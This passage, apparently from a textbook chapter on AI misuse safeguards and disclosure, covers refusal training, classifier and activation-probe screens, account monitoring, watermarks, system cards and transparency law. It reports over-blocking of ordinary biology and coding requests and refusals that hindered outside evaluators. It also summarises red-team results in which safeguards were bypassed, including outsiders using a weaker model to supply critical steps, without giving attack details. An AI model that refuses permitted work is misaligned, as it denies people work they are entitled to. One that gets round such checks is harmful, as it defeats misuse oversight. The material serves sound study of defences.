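Developers also train a language model on examples of harmful requests paired with refusals, and reward it for declining these while still answering similar harmless requests. This stops casual misuse and adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model. If the training goes too far, the model refuses ordinary questions, such as a nurse's question about which dose of a drug is fatal.

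Refusal training isn't enough on its own. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) say in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that current methods are not robust enough, which is why Google also monitors requests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that when an earlier version of Claude had only its training to protect it, 86% of testers' deliberate attempts to get past its safeguards succeeded. Adding a separate screen cut that to 4.4%. Most people who make harmful requests are less determined than these testers, so the model's training would stop a much larger share of ordinary harmful requests than the 86% figure suggests.

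### Screening requests and answers

A screen is usually a second, smaller model that reads each request, each answer or both, and scores how likely they are to be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the system can block the request, send it to a weaker model or refer it to a person. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more requests from honest users.

Because harmful requests are rare, even an accurate screen produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 out of 1,000,000 requests are harmful. A screen that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others produces 95 true flags and about 5,000 false ones. If a second, independent check of the flagged requests keeps 95% of the true flags and 2% of the false ones, about 90 true flags and 100 false ones remain.

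| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Share that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the first screen | 95 | about 5,000 | about 2% |
| Still flagged after the second check | about 90 | about 100 | about 47% |

If the company closed accounts based on the first screen alone, it would punish more than 50 honest users for every misuser. The second check leaves about 190 cases, few enough for people to read, and misses only about five of the harmful requests that the first screen caught.

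If *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *d* the share of those that the screen catches, and *f* the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags, then

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d+(1-p)\,f}$$

Even if the first screen caught every harmful request, the share of its flags that are correct would stay at about 2%. Halving the false alarms would nearly double that share. If the screen already catches most harmful requests, reducing false alarms is therefore the better way to improve it.

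The example also depends on the two checks being independent. Both could easily wrongly flag a harmless question about how a computer virus spreads. If the second check kept half of the false flags instead of 2%, only about 3.5% of the remaining flags would be right. Running two copies of the same check would therefore achieve very little.

### Using the model's internal activity

Reading every request with a second language model as capable as the first could double the cost of running the service. Interpretability research has produced a cheaper screen called a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the main model's activations. The simplest kind calculates

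$$\text{score} = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}+b)$$

where **h** is the list of activations at one token, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The developer obtains the weights **w** and the constant *b* by training on examples labelled harmful or harmless. (Like Karvonen and Marks's method for race and gender, this measures how far the activations lie along one direction.) A probe is cheap because the main model has already calculated **h** in order to write its answer.

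Anthropic uses a probe to screen all traffic for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A second stage examines whatever the probe flags, combining a probe with a separate classifier that reads the request and the answer together. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that probes and separate classifiers pick up partly different signals, so combining them works better than combining two checks of the same kind.

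In a month of real traffic, according to Anthropic, this system refused 0.05% of harmless requests and needed about 1% more computing. The earlier screen had added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and 23.7% to the computing. In the example above, a 0.05% rate would mean 500 harmless requests refused per million, five times as many as remain after the second check. Companies need a test with labelled cases to calculate a detection rate, because they don't know how many harmful requests they missed in real traffic.

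Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, tested a probe for detecting cyber misuse on Beam, a language model from their employer, Reflection AI. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and keeps a running memory of the conversation, so earlier messages affect the scores of later ones. The test used 6,282 transcripts of AI agents at work, 2,828 of which included something harmful. They also ran the probe on 3,217 harmless sessions in which real programmers worked with AI.

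| Threshold | Harmful transcripts caught | Harmless transcripts wrongly flagged | Ordinary coding sessions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (fewer alarms) | 80.2% | 0.98% | 0.09% |
| Loose (more alarms) | 94.1% | 5.44% | 0.56% |

On ordinary coding, the loose setting closely matches the first screen in the example. The harmless transcripts were harder to classify, since many resembled misuse. If all of a company's traffic were like that, about 54,000 of every million harmless requests would be flagged, and only about 0.2% of flags would be correct. So false flags mainly affect people who do legitimate security work.

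The probe's main advantages were that it needed little computing power and could locate harmful passages within transcripts. Running it on an extra chip reduced Beam's output by only 0.6%. The probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a large language model that read the same text. It also wrongly flagged more harmless passages, 10.8% compared with 7.2%, but it still did better on a measure that compares the two at equal false alarm rates. On ordinary coding sessions, Kimi K3 raised fewer false alarms. A language model had labelled the test cases, so the probe's scores partly measure agreement with that model's labels.

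Google has also put probes into Gemini. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further testing wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests and 6.7% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks, and it missed 8.6% of short attack requests. When Gemini 2.5 Flash decided the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain, the combination made fewer errors than either alone, though the margins of error were wide. It cost about a fiftieth as much as using Flash for everything.

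To set the threshold, Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because attacks are rare and the team almost never wants to block ordinary users. A company screening for help with biological weapons could reasonably choose very different weights. Choosing the weights is a judgement about how harmful each kind of mistake is, and the developer should write that judgement down.

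### Watching accounts over time

Some misuse can be detected only from the pattern of requests. Each of the fraudster's invented loan applications may look normal, but hundreds from one account look suspicious. Developers and deployers can log requests, look for unusual patterns, limit the number of requests per user, and suspend accounts. A limit of a few loan applications a month would stop this fraudster without inconveniencing many genuine applicants.

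The main drawback of monitoring for misuse is the loss of privacy. For Fable 5 and models of similar ability, Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. It says it logs every time a person looks at the data, uses the data only for safety, and nearly always deletes it after 30 days. A hospital or law firm may still be unable to accept those terms because of its confidentiality duties.

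Someone may also be using another customer's account. In one case in the September threat report, criminals stole a company's access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Cutting off the key would stop the criminals but also interrupt the company's service. The developer therefore needs a quick way to reach the company and replace the key.

### When the misuser is a paying customer

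The bank's sales staff have valid logins, so looking up an applicant with a low score resembles ordinary work. Much institutional misuse looks ordinary in the same way. Translating messages and sorting records are harmless tasks for most customers, but a security agency could use them to find dissidents. Anthropic says the misuse it disrupted included surveillance systems for identifying and monitoring dissidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) adds that the cases have ties to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen.

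Screening requests works poorly when the harm lies in the purpose, which the request may not reveal. Checking identities doesn't help much either, since a registered company or a government department will pass. A contract can name the permitted purpose, require the customer to record who used the system and why, and let the developer inspect those records. A bank with an AI scoring system can do something simpler and stop its sales staff from seeing the scores.

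These measures require some paperwork from honest customers. They are also hard to enforce, because the customer usually holds the evidence and the developer loses revenue if it cuts off a large customer. An outside auditor or regulator is therefore more useful against institutional misuse than against anonymous criminals, whom the developer has good reason to remove.

### Limiting access to Claude Mythos and Fable

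A developer can also restrict a powerful model to vetted users. In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release. It gave the model to selected organisations that defend computer systems or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. The restriction excluded smaller security teams as well as criminals.

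Less than three months later, Anthropic released a public version, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted. Claude Fable 5 is the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5, with more safeguards. When its classifiers detect a request about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, a weaker model answers and the system notifies the user. At launch, the company said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Because a weaker answer inconveniences users less than a refusal, the company could accept more false alarms.

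Even so, the safeguards severely limited some users. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology blocked, and when a journalist at Understanding AI asked "What is protein?", a weaker model answered. In August Anthropic retrained the biology classifier, which reduced these switches by about 85% in its own tests, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Questions about symptoms and lab results now usually get through. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, so professional biologists and drug developers cannot use Fable 5 for much of their work. Anthropic has since started a programme that gives verified life scientists looser safeguards on several of its models.

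Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that on 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals, and because the company couldn't check nationality in real time, it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding and debugging.

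Those extra false alarms may not have improved safety much. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found in the Amazon report. The company had an interest in that result, but if it is right, an attacker blocked from Fable 5 could have used another model. Anthropic defends such blocking as a deliberate "safety margin" that stops requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through.

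The September threat report found no misuse of Fable or Mythos models except for one case of distillation. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because Fable 5 was available for only about two months of the period the report covers, and the company can count only the misuse it detected.

### Marking generated content

Marking AI-generated content can help people recognise a fake, although it doesn't stop anyone from making one. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required chatbots to tell users that they are talking to an AI. Deepfakes need a label, and content that AI generated or altered needs a machine-readable mark, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

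Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains how a company can mark plain text. A language model can often choose between several equally good next words, such as "overcast" and "grey", and normally picks one at random. With a watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine the pick. The text reads the same, but anyone with the key can check whether its words match the picks the key would produce.

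Watermarks are easier to detect in longer texts, as a simplified case shows. Suppose each choice is between two equally likely words, so that a human writer would match the watermark's key half the time by chance. Someone then edits a watermarked text until only 65% of the choices still match. With 20 choices, a human text would match at least that well about 13% of the time, so the match is weak evidence of a watermark. With 200 choices, a human text would match that well less than once in 50,000 times.

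The watermark is weak in short passages, and in code and factual statements, where there is often only one right word. Each company has its own key, so a check for Claude's mark can't reveal whether another model wrote the text. The mark also doesn't identify the user or distinguish text Claude wrote from a person's text that Claude heavily edited.

A mark may suggest that honest users relied on AI more than they did. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude only to tidy or translate their own drafts could end up with an AI signature on them. That seems unlikely for light proofreading, since Claude chooses too few of the words, but a translation will carry the mark because Claude chooses all of them. Supported image files also get a signed note that Claude made or processed them.

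Marks are most useful against deception, such as a faked recording of a politician, but they do little for the victim of a fake nude, who is humiliated whether or not the image is marked. The EU therefore needed the ban as well as the marking rules.

### Reporting what was found

A developer that finds misuse should tell the people it harmed, the authorities where the law or the danger requires it, and other developers, since a banned user can simply move to a different model. Anthropic says it shared intelligence on its cases with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. A useful report states how the developer detected the misuse, how long it had gone on, which safeguard failed and what has changed since. Case studies should come with totals, including how many accounts the company reviewed, closed and later restored, because the restored accounts show what mistakes cost honest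 users. (Publishing too much detail might help attackers, which is a separate decision.)

Developers also need a way to receive reports from outsiders and decide which are urgent. After the June suspension, Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate each reported way around a safeguard on four questions:

- How much does it let someone do that existing tools do not?
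- How many kinds of harmful task does it work for?
- How little effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily could someone else find or obtain it?

The technique in the Amazon report would score low on the first question if weaker models can do the same work. An agreed scale might have helped the company and the government decide whether the technique justified suspending the models for everyone.

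### When anyone can download the model

Most of these controls work only while the developer runs the model on its own computers. If the developer publishes the model's parameters, or *weights*, anyone can run a private copy, and the developer can't see the requests and has no account to monitor or close. A responsible company can install its own probe, but someone who intends misuse won't. They can also leave out a text watermark, because it is added by the software that picks each word, and whoever runs the copy controls that software.

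Two safeguards remain in a downloaded copy: the gaps in the model's knowledge left by filtering the training data, and its training to refuse harmful requests. Both are less secure than before, because anyone who has the weights can change them. Licences and laws such as the nudification ban still apply, but enforcing them requires finding the misuser first. Once a model's weights are published, its developer also cannot recall copies from thousands of private computers, whereas Anthropic was able to suspend Fable 5 on the day it received the government's order.

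Keeping the weights private also stops employers from making corrections like Karvonen and Marks's themselves, and makes it harder for outside researchers to test a model thoroughly. Before publishing the weights, a developer should test what the model can do with every external safeguard switched off, since misusers will be able to run it that way. For a loan model, the main danger is fraud, and the gain in public scrutiny may be worth that risk. For a model that can plan cyber-attacks or help design viruses, it would be safer to let vetted researchers study the weights on the developer's own computers.

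## Deciding what to publish and what to withhold

A developer that keeps a model's weights private still has to decide what to publish about its training data, tests, known faults and safeguards. A deployer has similar choices. The bank could publish how often its loan model makes mistakes, the model's whole formula, or nothing.

### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

A *datasheet* describes a dataset. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets in 2018, taking the idea from the electronics industry, where components come with a sheet of specifications. A datasheet should explain why someone collected the data, what each record represents, who is missing from the data, how people labelled and cleaned the records, which uses would be unsuitable, and who maintains the dataset. The datasheet for the loan model's data would disclose that the records cover only people to whom the bank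 lent.

A *model card*, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, is a short description of a trained model. It lists the model's version, intended and excluded uses, test data, known limitations, and results for each group of people and for combinations of groups. The loan model's card would include the true positive rate for men and for women. It should also state what the score predicts, information that hospitals using the biased health algorithm needed.

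*System cards* are longer documents for large models. They also cover the safeguards around a model and attempts to misuse it. They have no fixed format, so developers choose which tests to include.

### What one system card reveals

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, is more than 200 pages long. As before, the two names refer to one model with different safeguards. (Their successors came out in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).)

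The main evidence on bias is a public benchmark called BBQ. One of its questions describes a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old at a book club and asks who was forgetful. With no further information, the right answer is "unknown", and the model answered all such questions correctly. When the question included enough information to identify the person, the model was right 89.9% of the time, and its mistakes leaned very slightly against stereotypes. The card also reports that the model treated opposing political views almost equally well.

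A bank could conclude that the model rarely falls back on stereotypes when it lacks information, but not that it would treat loan applicants equally, because the section on bias contains no paired tests of lending or hiring decisions. The BBQ results also combine age, race, sex and other characteristics into single figures, so the average could hide a weakness on one of them.

The results on misuse are more detailed. Anthropic tested the model alone and then on its consumer site, claude.ai, where a *system prompt* (standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message) tells it how to handle risky topics:

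| Test | Model alone | With claude.ai's system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests handled safely | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0% | 0.34% |
| Long conversations on child safety handled appropriately | 84% | 100% |
| Long conversations on suicide and self-harm handled appropriately | 60% | 94% |

For a company building its own product on the model, this table shows that the system prompt matters a great deal. The card also reports some setbacks. The model alone handled harmful requests slightly worse than recent Claude models, and it cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. Anthropic adds that its grading was strict, and that many of the failed answers discouraged drug use but included too much practical detail.

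But these figures don't show how much misuse succeeds in practice, because Anthropic ran the tests without the probes and monitoring it uses on real traffic, and real misusers may ask for different things. Anthropic ran most of the card's tests itself, though outside firms did try to get past the cyber safeguards. One firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, its testers did produce one by having a weaker model supply the critical steps. Failed attempts by outsiders are useful evidence, but a caution in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card also applies here: the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

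The card gives much less detail about training data. It lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, and describes how Anthropic's web crawler behaves. It doesn't give the proportions or name the main sources, so it is no substitute for a datasheet. Comparing models over time is also difficult, because Anthropic regularly revises its tests. The company reran older models for the new card, so readers should compare figures within one card rather than between cards.

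Readers should also check for corrections. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Fable 5 lists changes made two days after publication, including corrections to figures that had the wrong model name.

### How much companies disclose

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures disclosure by the companies that build large general-purpose models. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build the model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model and its release; and 36 cover its use and effects. The researchers ask each company for a report on its practices and, if it doesn't provide one, collect the public information themselves. Companies can respond to draft scores.

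| Edition | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 41 | 95 |

IBM got the highest score in 2025, and xAI and Midjourney tied for the lowest, with 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to aim for a very good one.

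The drop of 17 points overstates how much companies changed. The researchers replaced many indicators in 2025 and made others harder to satisfy. They also added four companies with low scores. Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so adding them accounts for roughly half of the drop. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

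Companies disclosed the least about training data, computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, even though a model trained on those questions may get a misleadingly high score.

A high score doesn't mean that a model is safe or fair. A company earns credit for risk testing by publishing its results, whether or not they were good, and it earns as many points for reporting the water it used in training as for reporting misuse. Measuring fairness across companies is even harder. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers of the most capable models rarely publish results on benchmarks for responsible AI, and that no standardised data exist for tracking fairness or explainability over time.

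### What the law requires companies to publish

Laws in California, New York and the EU now require some of these disclosures. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply mainly to developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU rules cover general-purpose models more widely and add extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk".

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act |
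|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Must publish | A framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a report with each new model | A safety framework | A summary of the training content |
| Must report serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Within 72 hours | "Without undue delay", for models with systemic risk |

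The EU requires developers to give technical documentation to regulators on request, and to give companies that build on a model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. Developers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for a first incident report, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

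These laws do little for the refused loan applicant. The two state laws are about catastrophes, such as a model helping someone kill dozens of people, so they don't require a developer to publish tests for bias, and they don't cover a bank's ordinary scoring model. Incident reports go to officials, and California exempts them from its public records law, although the state must publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027.

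This is part of a wider move towards private disclosure. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that both voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly lead to information being shared privately, which cannot by itself create public accountability. The nonprofit, which brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, reviewed more than 150 documents from or about 13 developers and found uneven progress, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026).

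### How publication can help the wrong people

People can game published criteria. Colombia used a poverty score to decide who qualified for welfare, and in the late 1990s local officials learned the formula. The economists Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover found that many households then began to score just low enough to qualify. Officials seem to have done much of the cheating, so hiding the formula only from applicants would not have prevented it.

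The case for keeping a criterion secret is strongest when the information is easy to fake and hard to check. An applicant can type a false income into a bank's form in seconds, but she cannot change her age, and she can improve her repayment record only by repaying. If the bank publishes that missed payments lower the score and customers respond by paying on time, the bank and its customers both gain.

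Detailed explanations can also reveal the model. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of *d* inputs:

$$\text{score} = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d$$

Someone who sees only scores needs *d* + 1 well-chosen queries to work out all the weights and the constant *b*. An explanation that lists every contribution can reveal them all in one query. For example, a bank might write to an applicant that she started at 600, lost 80 points for two missed payments and gained 20 for ten years in her job. Anyone who reads the letter can work out the bank's whole formula, which starts at 600, subtracts 40 for each missed payment and adds 2 for each year in the job. Smitha Milli and colleagues showed in 2019 that explanations based on gradients also make simple neural networks much easier to copy.

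Explanations can also leak training data. Reza Shokri and colleagues found that some explanations help an attacker guess whether a particular person's record was in the training data. A method that explains a decision by showing similar past cases may directly disclose the records of the people involved.

Descriptions of safeguards help attackers too. In 2025 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues examined 12 published defences for language models and designed attacks around how each one worked. Their attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the inventors of most had reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

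### The case against secrecy

The same experiment also supports publishing. The defences were weak before anyone attacked them, and outsiders could show this only because the inventors had described how they worked. Without those descriptions, customers would have kept trusting the original figures. Computer security has long followed the principle that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except a secret key. Many AI safeguards have no equivalent of a key, so the principle is a good aim for designers but doesn't justify publishing every filter today.

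Secrecy also makes it harder to discover that a system doesn't work. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for welfare fraud and refused to disclose its risk model, arguing that people could adjust their behaviour to avoid detection. That concern was reasonable, but in 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because nobody outside could check how the system worked or whether it discriminated. Amsterdam later disclosed far more about Smart Check, including its failures.

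Safeguards can make an AI system harder to scrutinise. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5, because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to a weaker model. The testers could not always tell which model had answered.

A developer that wants to withhold something should therefore have to name the attack that publication would make easier. "Security" is too vague a reason, and so is "gaming" if the criterion is someone's age. The developer should also show that someone independent can see the withheld material.

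### Choices between secrecy and full publication

As a compromise, a developer can publish a system's purpose, the kinds of data it uses and its test results, but not its exact thresholds. This lets the public judge whether the system is accurate and fair while giving fraudsters little help in evading it. It works only if the developer also limits queries, because someone who can submit hundreds of applications can find the thresholds by trial and error.

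Another option is to give a regulator or vetted researcher full access, so that an expert can test the bank's formula without revealing it to competitors and fraudsters. Courts already use a version of this for trade secrets, and some AI companies now let outside evaluators work inside the company. The regulator needs enough staff to use its access, though, and should publish its conclusions so that the public doesn't have to rely on the bank's word that someone has checked.

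A developer can also delay publication. Researchers who find a security flaw in software commonly give its maker about 90 days to fix it before publishing the details. The same approach suits a newly discovered way around an AI safeguard. The developer should set the date in advance, since a delay "until it is safe" may never end.

Finally, a developer can publish a summary. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* is a short numbered list of the main safety points of a launch, beginning with the model's ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws. Far more people will read this than a full system card. But the company chooses what goes into the summary, so readers should be able to compare it with the full card.

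Under SB 53, a developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers at least know that something is missing, and an investigator can later ask to see the unredacted version.

### Partnership on AI's recommendations

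Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft published in July, proposes using the accounting test of *materiality* to choose what goes into a company's public reports. Information is material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of a report's main readers. *Financial materiality* concerns investors and lenders, while *impact materiality* concerns effects on people, society and the environment, which matter more to governments, academics and civil society groups. Companies should leave out immaterial details because they can bury the important ones.

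The draft groups disclosures under four headings: governance, strategy, the management of risks and impacts, and metrics and targets. It also matches documents to readers. Financial filings are mainly for investors, regulators and insurers, while system cards are mainly for regulators, business customers, insurers and safety researchers. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) justify this matching by arguing that benchmark results may help a researcher or customer but probably mean little to an investor. Wallace works for Partnership on AI and Allison-Hope advises it, so their article defends the draft and is not an independent assessment. They also want companies to report on a regular schedule, using the same methods each year, which would make system cards easier to compare.

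The materiality test is a good remedy for 200-page documents that few people finish. But companies apply the test themselves, and a company with an embarrassing result has a reason to judge it immaterial. The list of readers also omits the individuals about whom a system makes decisions. The draft mentions their interests and asks companies to describe complaint procedures, but a refused applicant needs a letter about her own case, which a corporate report can't replace. The draft doesn't explain what to do when material information would help an attacker.

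### Applying the choices to fraud detection

Suppose the bank adds a second model that flags loan applications as possible fraud. Openness is harder here than for the loan model, because some of the people reading the bank's disclosures will be fraudsters. The law also demands less. The EU's AI Act excludes systems for detecting financial fraud from its high-risk category for credit scoring, so more depends on what the bank decides to disclose. A reasonable division would be:

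| Information | The public | The person flagged | A regulator or vetted researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, broad kinds of data, and the part people play | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accuracy, and false alarms by group | Yearly totals | The same totals | Full test data |
| Facts that caused a flag | No | Those the person can correct or prove | Yes |
| Exact rules, weights and threshold | No | No | Yes |
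| A fraud scheme that got past the model | A summary, after the repair | Promptly, if it harmed them | Promptly |

The yearly totals would be informative without helping fraudsters much. If the bank flags 300 of 10,000 applications and confirms fraud in 90 of them, readers learn that it didn't confirm fraud in 70% of flagged cases, but not how to avoid a flag. If the model flags 1% of honest applicants in one group and 4% in another, a journalist or consumer group can ask why. The bank should publish these figures even if they are unflattering, because embarrassment alone doesn't create a security risk.

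The third row requires the most care. A full counterfactual explanation would show a fraudster which answer to change next time. The bank can instead ask for evidence that an honest person can easily supply, for instance, "We could not confirm your employer. Please send a recent payslip or ask your employer to contact us." This gives an honest applicant a way to clear her name, and checking the payslip with the employer makes forgery riskier. In some cases the bank cannot write even that much. Many countries, for example, forbid a bank that has reported suspected money laundering from alerting the customer. Review by an independent person with access to the file then becomes more important, because the customer cannot challenge a reason she is not allowed to know.

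The bank can use Partnership on AI's two kinds of materiality to decide where to report the figures. Large fraud losses could affect the bank's finances, so they belong in its financial report. The false alarms probably wouldn't change an investor's decision, but they matter to the people wrongly flagged, so they belong in a report on the bank's social impact. Under governance, the bank should name the executive responsible for the system, and under management, it should explain how people can contest a flag and how quickly the bank must respond.

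## Testing whether explanations help people judge decisions

A faithful explanation of the bank's refusal is useful to the employee who reviews the applicant's complaint only if it helps the employee make better decisions, and in particular notice when the score is wrong. Researchers have mostly tested this on doctors and on volunteers recruited online, who receive a model's advice and then decide for themselves.

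### Four effects that studies often confuse

An explanation can have any of these effects without the others:

- People like it or find it clear.
- They trust the system more.
- They make more correct decisions.
- They notice when the system is wrong or unfair.

The first two are easy to measure with a questionnaire, and the results are usually good. Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* and found a moderate positive link between explainability and trust. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), full explanations raised programmers' average trust from 3.41 to 3.99 out of 5. But more trust is an improvement only if the system is trustworthy.

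Accuracy can also mislead. Suppose loan officers get a model's advice on whether to lend, and explanations make them more willing to follow it:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Officers follow right advice | 85% of the time | 95% of the time |
| Officers follow wrong advice | 50% of the time | 90% of the time |
| Correct decisions if 80% of the advice is right | 78% | 78% |
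| Correct decisions if 60% of the advice is right | 71% | 61% |

If *a* is the share of advice that is right, and officers follow right advice at rate *r* and wrong advice at rate *w*, then

$$\text{accuracy} = a\,r + (1-a)(1-w)$$

The explanations left the officers almost unable to catch mistakes, which matters once the model gets worse. Following wrong advice is called *over-reliance*. At 80%, a study that reported only accuracy would show no effect from the explanations.

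Accuracy can rise even if people get no better at spotting errors. If *r* and *w* go up by the same amount, accuracy improves whenever the model is right more than half the time. Something like this may have happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). Explanations raised the share of cases in which people followed right advice or rejected wrong advice by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but the study found no evidence that they helped people tell right advice from wrong.

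### What a sound experiment includes

A good experiment compares people working alone, people with the model's advice, and people with the same advice plus an explanation. Without the advice-only group, researchers can't tell whether the explanation helped or the advice did. They should assign people to the groups at random and give each group the same number of equally hard cases.

Some of the AI's advice must be wrong, and the researchers should report the results for those cases separately. To test whether people notice bias, they should include mistakes that follow a pattern, such as marking down everyone over a certain age.

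Researchers can also test explanations by deliberately making them wrong. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test in which clinicians chose insulin doses with a model's help. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the reasons so they no longer matched the contributions the model had given them, and didn't tell the clinicians. If people are just as confident and accurate with shuffled reasons as with real ones, they probably aren't using the content of the reasons.

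### Clinicians and deliberately biased models

The best-known test of whether explanations expose bias is a randomised trial by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. In the trial, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions, including chest X-rays, of patients with acute respiratory failure. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

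Each clinician saw two patients without AI, then three with advice from a standard model and three with advice from a deliberately biased one. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also got a heatmap showing which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. For a biased model, the heatmap highlighted something irrelevant, such as low bone density (Malcom and Smith, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*).

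Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change from that figure in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| | Advice only | Advice and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased models lowered accuracy much more than the standard one raised it. The heatmaps recovered only 2.3 points of the loss, which could easily be chance (the interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2). Even a recovery of 7.2 points would leave more than a third of the loss. The extra mistakes were mainly diagnoses of conditions that the patients didn't have, according to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors. Jabbour told the magazine that the team had made the heatmaps obviously wrong and was surprised that the clinicians still relied on the biased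 advice.

The trial tested only heatmaps, in an online survey. Clinicians also had little chance to see a pattern in just three biased cases. Hospital staff who used a biased model for months might notice more. But regulators shouldn't assume that they would, and US guidance had recommended explanations partly to protect against such errors.

### What larger reviews found

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) summarises two earlier experiments that had already given reason to doubt that explanations help. Zhang and colleagues asked people to predict incomes with a model's help, and found that explanations had no significant effect on trust and could make the joint decisions less accurate. In Bansal and colleagues' study, people accepted advice more readily when it came with an explanation, but their decisions were no more accurate.

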